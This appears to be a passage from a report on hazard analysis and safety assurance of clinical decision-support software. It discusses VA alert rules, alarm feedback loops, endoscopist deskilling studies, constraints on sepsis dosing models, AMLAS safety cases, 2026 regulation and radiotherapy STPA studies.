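In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They interviewed VA experts and limited the study to one record system, Oracle Cerner Millennium. They concentrated on the clinicians, the health IT team that maintains the alert rules, and the software. Their diagram includes the vendor and the hospital administrators, but they did not have time under the contract to analyse them in detail.

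In the control structure, each medical specialty has a clinical council that reviews clinicians' requests for new alert rules. The council passes useful requests to the health IT team, which decides whether each is technically feasible and, if so, writes and deploys the rule. The software applies the rules to patients' records and sends alerts to clinicians. If a rule is faulty, the IT team usually finds out only when a clinician chooses to submit a ticket.

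The six losses include burnout among staff as well as death and injury, so an excess of alerts counts as a harm even if no patient suffers. Thomas and colleagues checked each controller for the four types of unsafe control action and developed 13 of the resulting entries into loss scenarios. They say neither list is complete.

The VA's tools are rule-based, not machine-learned. The report's "model rules", about a third of the total, are ready-made rules from the vendor. The study is therefore evidence of how an institution looks after decision support, not of how a learned model would behave. Most of the institutional problems would probably carry over to learned models, and some would be worse because people can't read a learned model to see what it does, as they can with a written rule.

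The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. Thomas and colleagues describe clinicians who dismiss alerts out of habit to get their work done, and suggest this may be partly because the VA has about 70% more rules than the "civilian side". Serious warnings can look the same as trivial ones. Clinicians override about 90% of alerts, but this figure includes notices whose only button is "OK", so it overstates how many real warnings they reject.

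This supports the link from irrelevant alerts to ignored alerts. The report does not describe the link from missed patients back to new rules, and one finding counts against it. The IT team gets no structured feedback from the VA's investigations of harmful events, so a new rule after such an event would have to come through a clinical council or some other route. The full alarm loop remains a plausible hypothesis.

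The report has better evidence for a different loop. The vendor's rules often don't fit the VA's standards, so the IT team writes extra rules to fill the gaps. The vendor's next update may conflict with those rules and create more repair work. If the team fixes the conflicts by adding still more rules, the collection grows and becomes harder to maintain, whether or not clinicians are ignoring alerts. Little counteracts this growth, since the IT team's listed control actions include accepting, writing, deploying and fixing a rule, but not retiring one.

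Learned models can also create the conditions for the alarm loop. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an external test in which Epic's sepsis model gave alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Such performance would give clinicians a reason to stop answering the alarm and managers a reason to add another.

### Who learns that an alarm was wrong?

Some paths in the control structure never return feedback to anyone. Kim gives the example of an alert for patients who take a certain drug and are overdue for a laboratory test. The record system's internal code for the drug changes, but nobody updates the alert rule, so it still searches for the old code and the alert stops. The IT team may take the silence as a sign that the rule is working, and may also believe that another group has already updated it.

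A false alarm at least reaches someone. The table follows four kinds of error on the hypothetical ward.

| Error | Who could notice, and when | Why the news may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The nurse within minutes, or the doctor when a blood culture comes back negative days later | Dismissing an alarm takes one tap, and reporting it takes a form. |
| Missed patient | The doctor, hours later, when the patient is obviously ill | The doctor treats the patient and may not think about the alarm. |
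| Alarm that has stopped working | Anyone who expected an alarm and did not get one | It looks the same as a quiet week. |
| Model that has slowly become less accurate | Someone who compares scores with outcomes over several months | Often nobody has that job. |

A hospital that relies on staff reports will hear mostly about false alarms. If it responded by raising the alarm threshold, complaints would fall. The system would miss more patients, but hardly anyone would report them.

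Reports can also take a long time to arrive. If each clinician who sees a faulty alert has a 2% chance of reporting it, the first report will take an average of 50 encounters. The VA keeps detailed logs for only 30 days. If a rule broke on 1 March and a clinician reported it on 15 April, the IT team could no longer compare the logs from before and after the fault.

Even a prompt report has no effect unless someone acts on it. Thomas and colleagues found that no one at the VA was formally responsible for the clinical content of the rules. Nobody had the job of checking whether a rule had become obsolete because of a new treatment guideline, how often it gave false alerts, or whether it had unintended effects. A few specialties, such as pharmacy, had enthusiasts who did some of this checking informally. Many other groups assumed that the IT team was responsible.

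One rule automatically updates the dosing weight, which is used to calculate doses, to the patient's latest measured weight. This helps on wards where doctors forget to enter a dosing weight. In cancer care, however, doctors want to fix the weight for a course of chemotherapy, and a routine visit elsewhere can change it and force them to review the plan. An owner for the rule could settle this conflict. The VA records the reason for each rule at approval, which many organisations fail to do, but it does not link that record to the live rule. Someone who later wants to change the rule may not be able to find out what it was for.

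The VA investigated harmful events, but these investigations did not make up for the lack of an owner. The IT team's experts said they had never received feedback from an investigation, even when a rule had directly contributed to the harm. The team also had no record of past events involving rules, so it could not look for patterns. Thomas and colleagues list other weaknesses, including too little computing capacity and no apparent legal requirement to do a hazard analysis before using the software.

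On the ward, the nurse is often the first to learn that an alarm is wrong but cannot switch it off, and the committee that can may hear about the problem months later or not at all. A team can find such gaps by listing, for each tool in the control structure, who would first learn of an error and who can stop the tool, and then tracing how a report would get from one to the other.

In strict STPA, missing feedback is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. There is a good case for also listing it as a hazard: "The hospital uses an alarm whose failure would not become known to anyone able to stop it." This statement meets the definition of a hazard and can be true while the alarm is working perfectly, so tests of the alarm cannot reveal the problem. Thomas and colleagues kept to the stricter form. Their three main hazards were substandard care, unusable technology and unauthorised access to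 data.

### Loss of the skill needed to check the tool

Doctors who rely on a tool get less practice working without it. If their skills then decline, they become worse at catching the tool's mistakes and have more reason to rely on it. This would be a reinforcing loop with a long delay, and the hospital would get no feedback about it unless someone measured how well doctors work without the tool.

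The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

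| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

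In a trial that compared only the last two rows, the software would appear to raise detection by 2.9 points. Detection with the software on was still 3.1 points lower than in the first row, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such software for this reason. The same problem could arise when a hospital withholds a model's scores for some patients to serve as a comparison group. If the same doctors use the scores for everyone else, the comparison patients may get worse care than they would have before the hospital introduced the model.

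There are serious objections to blaming the software for the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the three months before the software was introduced to 1,382 in the three months after. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to more typical results after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, though these are too rare for that to be very reassuring. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the effect.

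In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling" and call the change skill reallocation instead. Doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

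This is a fair point about what skill means, but the Polish figures give it little support. If doctors had moved their effort to something more useful, one might expect detection with the software on to be better than before it arrived, and it was not. The benefit could lie in something the study did not measure. In a published reply to critics, three of its authors called the study hypothesis-generating.

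A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before and during their use of AI software and after its removal. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
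|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial could also have missed a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%.

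The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues with more than 4,700 matched examinations at a single centre. Detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The research team included developers of the software. Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

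The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. A hospital can therefore reasonably consider loss of skill as a loss scenario, but the effect is not established. None of the three studies directly measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the software's mistakes, which is the most important link in the loop.

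### How hospitals monitor deployed models

Among American hospitals that use predictive AI, 82% said in a 2024 federal survey that they evaluated its accuracy, 74% that they checked for bias, and 79% that they did some evaluation or monitoring after a model went into use (Healthcare Dive). Fewer hospitals ran these checks on most or all of their models, according to ASTP (2025), the federal brief behind these figures.

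Other publications give lower figures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after implementation, and most of those did not continuously check for drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's accuracy. The gap between 79% and 58.1% may come from how researchers count. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, for example, counts a hospital only if it evaluated most or all of its predictive models. A hospital that monitors one of its ten models could be counted in the higher figure but not the lower one.

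These answers are also self-reported by hospitals, and "monitoring" could mean a weekly check or a single check after launch. A single check can mislead because a model's performance varies over time. The October review describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across different periods, so a hospital that checked it once could have found a value near either end of that range.

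Monitoring is also uneven. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 hospitals using predictive models, in which 61% of the hospitals evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% assessed bias. Rates were higher in well-resourced health systems than in rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. Staff at a rural hospital are therefore less likely to find out if a model works badly for their patients.

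Three quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Clinicians, data scientists and managers may each check what they know best, or each group may assume that another is doing the evaluation, as many did at the VA.

Regular accuracy checks would still miss the alarm loop, because a model that ranks patients well will continue to do so even if nurses gradually stop responding to its alarms. The hospital would have to track over months how often a nurse comes to the bedside in response to an alarm. The VA's system already produces data on how often clinicians override each alert, but nobody there is assigned to read it.

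## From an identified hazard to a safety constraint and evidence

The VA could address its unread override data with a safety constraint requiring a named person to review the figures every month and giving that person the authority to withdraw a rule. This constrains the institution, but for many unsafe control actions a team could instead constrain the model, the screen or the clinician's procedure. The choice affects which causes the constraint covers, who has to comply with it, and how to check that it works.

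### Four constraints for one hazard

Suppose software in an intensive care unit recommends vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. These drugs raise blood pressure within minutes, so clinicians usually change the dose gradually. A sudden increase can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. The hazard is a sudden, large change in a patient's dose. One unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is the software recommending a large change in dose when the patient's condition does not call for one.

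Doses in the table are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Constraint on | Requirement | How to check it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model must not recommend a dose more than 0.75 above or below the current one. | Run the model on old records and count the large changes. | The record gives the wrong current dose. |
| Interface | The screen must show the current dose beside the recommended one and highlight a large change. | Watch clinicians use the screen in simulated cases. | Clinicians stop noticing the highlight. |
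| Procedure | The doctor must choose a dose before seeing the advice, and a second clinician must confirm any large change. | Audit the notes and observe the ward. | Nobody is free to confirm it at night. |
| Institution | The hospital must name someone who reviews all large changes each week and can switch the advice off. | Check that the reviews happen and lead to action. | The reviewer gets other duties. |

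The constraint on the model is the easiest to test, because developers can use thousands of old records without involving a patient. But it doesn't prevent a nurse from miscalculating a dose. The second clinician might catch that error too, if there is time. The weekly review comes too late to protect the first patients affected, but it could show that the other safeguards have stopped working.

A constraint can also create a new hazard. A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need much more of the drug immediately, and a model that can never recommend a large change would give bad advice. The context specified in the unsafe control action excludes such patients, but the constraint on the model still applies to them because developers may have no reliable way to identify them in the data. A hospital could reasonably prefer to let the model recommend large changes and require the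 doctor to double-check them.

### From a dose jump to a change in training

This hazard comes from the analysis in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), which started from a published model that recommends fluids and vasopressors. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied SHARD's guide words to the delivery of vasopressors. They found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a sudden change between two doses, and a delay. They left out the guide word "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment helps.

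The team then worked backwards from the sudden change through the ward's workflow and listed 19 possible causes. Five are in the model's design and training, such as inputs that don't describe the patient well enough. The others include a kinked drug line, a nurse's calculation error, another patient's test results, and a doctor who accepts a sharp change because of automation bias. Most of these would remain even if the model were perfect.

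Jia and colleagues wrote one main requirement for the model: "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice". Five supporting requirements cover the model's inputs, reward, training penalties and settings, and the choice of patients.

The model uses reinforcement learning but learned from records of past treatment instead of trying doses on patients. It chooses among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. In training, it gains 15 points if a patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 if not, and signs of organ failure affect its score along the way. The scoring did not discourage sudden changes in dose.

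Jia and colleagues made two alterations. They gave the model a new input, the change relative to the previous dose, and they added a term to the cost that training minimises:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the model's other objectives. The typical dose at the highest level is 0.786, so a jump from no drug to that level exceeds the limit by 0.036 and adds a penalty of 0.036λ. A change from 0.27 to 0.786 adds no penalty.

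They tested both versions on the records of 2,160 patients whom they had kept out of training.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one change above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, as recorded | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Altered model | 170 (8%) |

The alterations reduced the number of affected patients by 77.5%, and Jia and colleagues conclude that the model now meets the main requirement. This is a generous reading of "close to clinician practice", since the model's rate is still nearly three times the clinicians'. A numerical limit, such as "no more than 4% of patients", would have defined before the test what counted as meeting the requirement.

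The limit of 0.75 also excludes some very large relative changes. A rise from 0.04 to 0.786 is almost twentyfold, but the difference is 0.746, so it incurs no penalty and is not counted. Zero large changes would be a poor target, however, because the clinicians made such changes for 60 patients and may have had good reasons. A penalty suits this hazard better than an absolute limit because it discourages large changes without forbidding them.

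The study's workflow also constrains the doctor, who first recommends a dose, then sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Jia and colleagues chose this order so that later trials could measure how much the model's advice influences doctors. They suggest dropping the doctor's initial recommendation once people trust the model, but automation bias would probably be hardest to notice then.

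The paper collects its results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The top claim is that the ward controls the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Narrower claims support it, and these rest on evidence such as the counts of dose changes. A reader can see which branches of the argument are unfinished. The paper fills in the branch for sudden dose changes and leaves those for fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards for later.

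### The AMLAS method

Researchers at York also published a general six-stage method for building such arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The table gives examples of the stages for the hypothetical ward's sepsis alarm.

| Stage | Example for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | The alarm must warn of sepsis early enough for doctors to start treatment within the stated time. |
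| 2. Safety requirements | It must detect 90% of cases before doctors suspect them, even if one monitor reading is missing. |
| 3. Data management | The records must come from similar monitors, cover all age groups on the ward and have reliable labels. |
| 4. Model learning | Developers train the model, test it and record their choices. |
| 5. Verification | Testers check each requirement on data that nobody used in development. |
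| 6. Deployment | The hospital connects the model to its record system and tests the two together. |

At the end of each stage, the team adds a section to the safety case. If a test fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect different data or rewrite a requirement.

The second stage turns a hazard into something developers can measure. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to set limits for performance and for robustness, meaning how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. They warn against relying on a single measure, because some errors do more harm than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

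They also tell teams to consider the people who oversee the model, and any automation bias, when deciding what to require of it. A team that assumes doctors will catch most bad advice can set a looser requirement for the model, but if that assumption is wrong, the model may meet the requirement and still be unsafe on the ward.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component. It takes the system's safety requirements as input and assumes they are correct, so a hazard that the earlier analysis missed is unlikely to appear in the safety case. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, where a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. In this version, developers write plans for training and testing instead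 of only specifying datasets, and they often train the model in a simulator.

### Four dangerous scenarios for the AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment has no simulator good enough for finding safety limits, as Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, another reinforcement-learning model for fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the model's developers used the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the model assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each drug.

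Expert clinicians helped define four scenarios in which a patient probably gets too much or too little treatment. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
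| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Mean blood pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

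The original AI Clinician chose the unsafe option less often than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in C was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty, set by trial and error, for every decision that matched a scenario.

Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original model made 20,079 and the retrained model made 18,929. The retrained model therefore made 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original model. Its overall rate was only 1.9% because most decision points involved patients in none of the four conditions. Among patients in one of these conditions, it still chose the unsafe option about one time in eight.

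These counts come from the training data. AMLAS requires separate data for verification, and without it nobody can tell whether the improvement would carry over to new patients. Festor and colleagues say they did not address two other parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in use.

It is also uncertain how many of the "unsafe" decisions were mistakes. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, which may have been deliberate. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment, and others may have needed high blood pressure because of a brain injury. Festor and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They did not assess patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions. The study therefore measures agreement with four expert rules, and its link to harm depends on the experts' judgement.

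### Testing the doctor as a safeguard

The safety case for sudden dose changes includes the doctor's final decision as a barrier. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested such a barrier in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients and chose doses before and after receiving advice. The researchers wrote the advice and made it dangerously wrong for two of the six patients.

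Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if physicians who asked for a senior opinion are included. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Eye-tracking worked for half of the physicians. These physicians looked at unsafe advice more than at safe advice, but they did not go back to the chart or monitor more often to investigate it.

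A rough calculation suggests why a hospital might want constraints on both the model and the doctor. Suppose the model advises doctors on 1,000 patients, and the doctors stop 83% of the large dose changes it recommends. If it recommends large changes for 35% of patients, as the original York model did, about 60 patients would still get a sudden change because of the advice. At the altered model's rate, about 13 would. The 83% may overstate what doctors would catch on a ward, because the planted errors were extreme and unusually frequent.

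### Checking a hazard analysis against hospital records

Records can also help test whether the causes in a hazard analysis are real. *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) analysed the use of beta-blockers after chest surgery. These drugs reduce the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Patients who took them before the operation should continue afterwards. This is difficult after removal of the oesophagus, because the patient can't swallow and some common beta-blockers have no injectable form.

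The team used SHARD to identify five hazards and examined one, a patient not getting the beta-blocker. A nurse might withhold it because the patient's blood pressure is low, perhaps from an epidural (pain relief given near the spine). Other possible causes were a missing prescription, the wrong form of the drug, too few staff and a failed pump.

Jia and colleagues then took six variables from 7,202 hospital stays, including surgery, epidurals, low blood pressure and beta-blockers before and after the operation. An algorithm searched for a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects variables whose values depend on each other directly. The links are statistical and do not establish causation.

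The network linked low blood pressure to beta-blocker use after surgery, as the team expected. It also linked epidurals to beta-blocker use, but not to low blood pressure. The team wondered whether nurses were withholding beta-blockers from all patients with epidurals, even those with normal blood pressure.

The team examined the order of events for 141 patients with epidurals. None of them had both taken beta-blockers beforehand and had chest surgery, so there was usually no reason to give them the drug. This explained the link between epidurals and missed doses without assuming that nurses had behaved unusually. The team concluded that low blood pressure was a real cause of missed doses but that epidurals were not, and left epidurals out of the safety argument.

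That last step seems premature. Low blood pressure followed the epidural in 88 of the 141 cases. The hazard concerns patients who had both the surgery and the earlier prescription, and this group included none, so the records could not confirm or rule out the epidural as a cause for them. Jia and colleagues recommend collecting data on such patients, and until someone does, the cause should probably stay on the list.

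The team also used the records to quantify the hazard. Among patients who took beta-blockers before chest surgery, the estimated chance of atrial fibrillation was 49% for those who got the drug afterwards and 60% for those who did not. Some of this gap could be because patients with low blood pressure were sicker and less likely to get the drug. The database had no information on staffing or pump failures, so the team could not check those causes.

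### Is partial evidence better than an accuracy figure?

Overall accuracy can hide poor detection of a condition. In the medication study, the network predicted atrial fibrillation with 72% accuracy but only 6% sensitivity. Like the sepsis alarm that never sounded, it was accurate mainly because most patients did not have the condition.

Estimates of a treatment policy's overall value can mislead in the same way. Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 0 for the clinicians, on a scale based on the model's own rewards. Those figures do not show that the model had made over 20,000 unsafe recommendations. Retraining lowered its estimated value to 90, partly because the new estimate includes the added penalties, so a developer maximising only the original reward would have had no reason to retrain.

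The best argument for evidence that applies to only one hazard is that people can challenge it more specifically than they can challenge an accuracy figure. A reader can trace the count of sudden dose changes back to a requirement, a cause and a way in which patients get hurt. A doctor who thinks that 0.75 is the wrong limit can say so, and the developers can repeat the count with another limit or after the next retraining.

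Reducing one hazard can increase another. A model that avoids sudden changes might start the drug too late, a hazard also on the York team's list, and the published counts would not reveal the delay. Developers should therefore repeat the tests for every hazard each time they alter the model. Some hazards do not appear in the records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid that a patient loses through the skin and breath. The software has no record of this loss, so it may recommend more fluid even when the doctor can see that the patient is already swollen with it.

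Meeting a constraint on recorded data also doesn't show that care would be safer, because the data, like the opioid records, don't show what would have happened under different treatment. Jia and colleagues ran no trial and present their analysis as a way to reduce risk before one. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from old records.

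### What the rules require in late 2026

England has the most direct legal requirement for hazard analysis of decision support. Two mandatory standards cover health IT, including clinical decision support, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt the software. Both groups must do a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Developers must also keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

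Splitting the duty this way suits decision support because a developer can constrain the model and the screen, but only the hospital can constrain its own procedures and staffing. Whether nurses have time to check alarms, for example, is a natural question for the hospital's risk assessment. Jia and colleagues object that the standards assume conventionally written software, so a team may have to add its own questions about retraining the model. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) reports that NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to take account of AI. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

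Software that counts as a medical device usually also falls under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. NHS England says following ISO 14971 does not replace DCB0129. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse and to collect information after a product goes on sale, but it was not written for machine learning. A companion guide, AAMI 34971, offers advice on applying the standard but does not impose a separate legal duty. It adds hazards such as users trusting the software too much and models changing after release.

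In the United States, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, so the exclusion would not cover a program that diagnoses moles from photographs. To qualify, the software must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves.

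This last condition concerns how users interact with the tool, but it depends on what the developer intends and does not require anyone to measure whether clinicians do the review. The physicians in Chanda's study could check the model's sources and still followed some of its wrong answers.

The January 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's policy. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". The FDA does not define that term, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

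Law firms describe the FDA's treatment of automation bias differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of what counts as supporting a clinician. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says software for time-critical decisions remains a device and the FDA still warns about automation bias. Both could be right if the FDA now considers these points under the condition on independent review. A vendor of a sepsis alarm should not assume that the alarm is exempt.

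The EU's AI Act addresses both user interaction and feedback loops. Developers must design high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet bind developers. The wording on loops may also leave gaps. A vendor that trains a new version every year on hospital records could argue that its product does not continue to learn. Loops can also form around a model that never changes, as when nurses learn to ignore its alarms.

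## How well the analysis finds the hazards that matter

A hospital can follow all of these rules and still miss the main danger to its patients in its hazard analysis. There are at least four reasonable standards for judging whether an analysis succeeded.

| Standard | A fair test | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| The list includes the hazards that later occur | Fix the list before the first patient, then compare it with every incident | A radiotherapy clinic compared its STPA with over 600 treatment sessions, but it had revised the list during the first year |
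| The method finds hazards that others miss | Similar teams analyse the same system with different methods | Several comparisons, mostly with an older analysis by another team |
| Different teams agree | Two teams apply the same method separately | Tested for FMEA, with poor agreement, but not in the radiotherapy STPAs |
| Fewer patients come to harm | Compare clinics that did the analysis with clinics that did not | Not measured in the radiotherapy STPAs |

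Whether a hazard analysis reduces harm to patients matters most and is hardest to test. Potts, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014) that safety should improve after a good analysis, but that it would be difficult to separate its effect from those of other changes. Serious harm may also be so rare that a single clinic would wait years to see a difference. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing lists of hazards.

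### Two analyses of adaptive radiotherapy

In conventional radiotherapy, staff plan the treatment from an earlier scan and deliver the same plan at every session. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the machine scans the patient at the start of each session, software helps produce a new plan for that day's anatomy, and staff correct and approve it while the patient waits on the table. If they take too long, the organs may move again and the plan may no longer fit.

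*Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) examines Varian's Ethos system at Massachusetts General Hospital. The hospital's cancer record system came from another company, so staff had to transfer some information by hand. The analysis team included four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses. They met for an hour a month for a year and worked several more hours between meetings. Doctors and the therapists who operate the machine gave feedback on the workflow.

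The team identified 119 control actions and 496 unsafe control actions. Of the unsafe ones, 448 could delay or strain the workflow and 262 could lead to incorrect delivery of radiation, so many could do both. The most common causes were distraction or forgetting a step, rushing, and poor training. The team judged that existing checks would catch 257 of the unsafe actions and looked for safeguards against the other 239. The hospital then introduced a training requirement for staff, a team meeting before each session and a review by another physicist afterwards.

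*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) examines Accuray's Radixact machine with its Synchrony software. In tomotherapy, the radiation source circles the patient. While the beam is on, the machine typically takes an X-ray image every three to six seconds, estimates where the tumour has moved and adjusts the beam to follow it. Staff choose the tracking settings and can stop the beam, but nobody has time to approve each adjustment.

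Four physicists from outside the hospital led this analysis, and two physicists and two radiation therapists at the hospital supplied the local knowledge. From 21 control actions they derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 loss scenarios. In one unsafe action, a therapist loads the plan without entering tracking settings for that patient. The therapist may believe the default settings are adequate, or a colleague may have recorded the right settings in the wrong place. The teams pursued 61 scenarios in detail. The resulting measures included guidance on the settings and tests of how much they affect tracking. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 working hours for a similar analysis.

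Neither study identifies which parts of the software are machine-learned. Foote and colleagues cite other research that calls the Ethos workflow AI-driven, and the part most likely to be machine-learned is the outlining of organs on the day's scan. Hindmarsh and colleagues treat the vendor's tracking algorithms as black boxes and do not describe how Synchrony builds its model of the patient's movement or rebuilds it during treatment. Both studies are therefore better evidence about how people supervise automation than about the particular ways learned models fail.

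### What the first year of treatment confirmed

Massachusetts General has delivered more than 600 adaptive sessions on Ethos, and Foote and colleagues report that staff have not observed any unsafe control action that was missing from the list. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the list is complete. The team began the analysis before the first treatment, when none of its members had used Ethos on patients, but added what staff learned during the first year, so the list is partly a record of that year. It also has about four entries for every step of the workflow, so most mishaps would fit one of them. Even if the team had fixed the list in advance, 600 sessions without an unlisted unsafe control action would be statistically compatible with a rate of one every 200 sessions.

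Staff feedback during the year mostly led to small changes in documents and workflows. Foote and colleagues write that the new safeguards have reduced the impact of unsafe actions by making staff more aware of weak points, but have not stopped those actions. The researchers could not measure the effect on error rates because the hospital was changing the workflow and the analysis at the same time.

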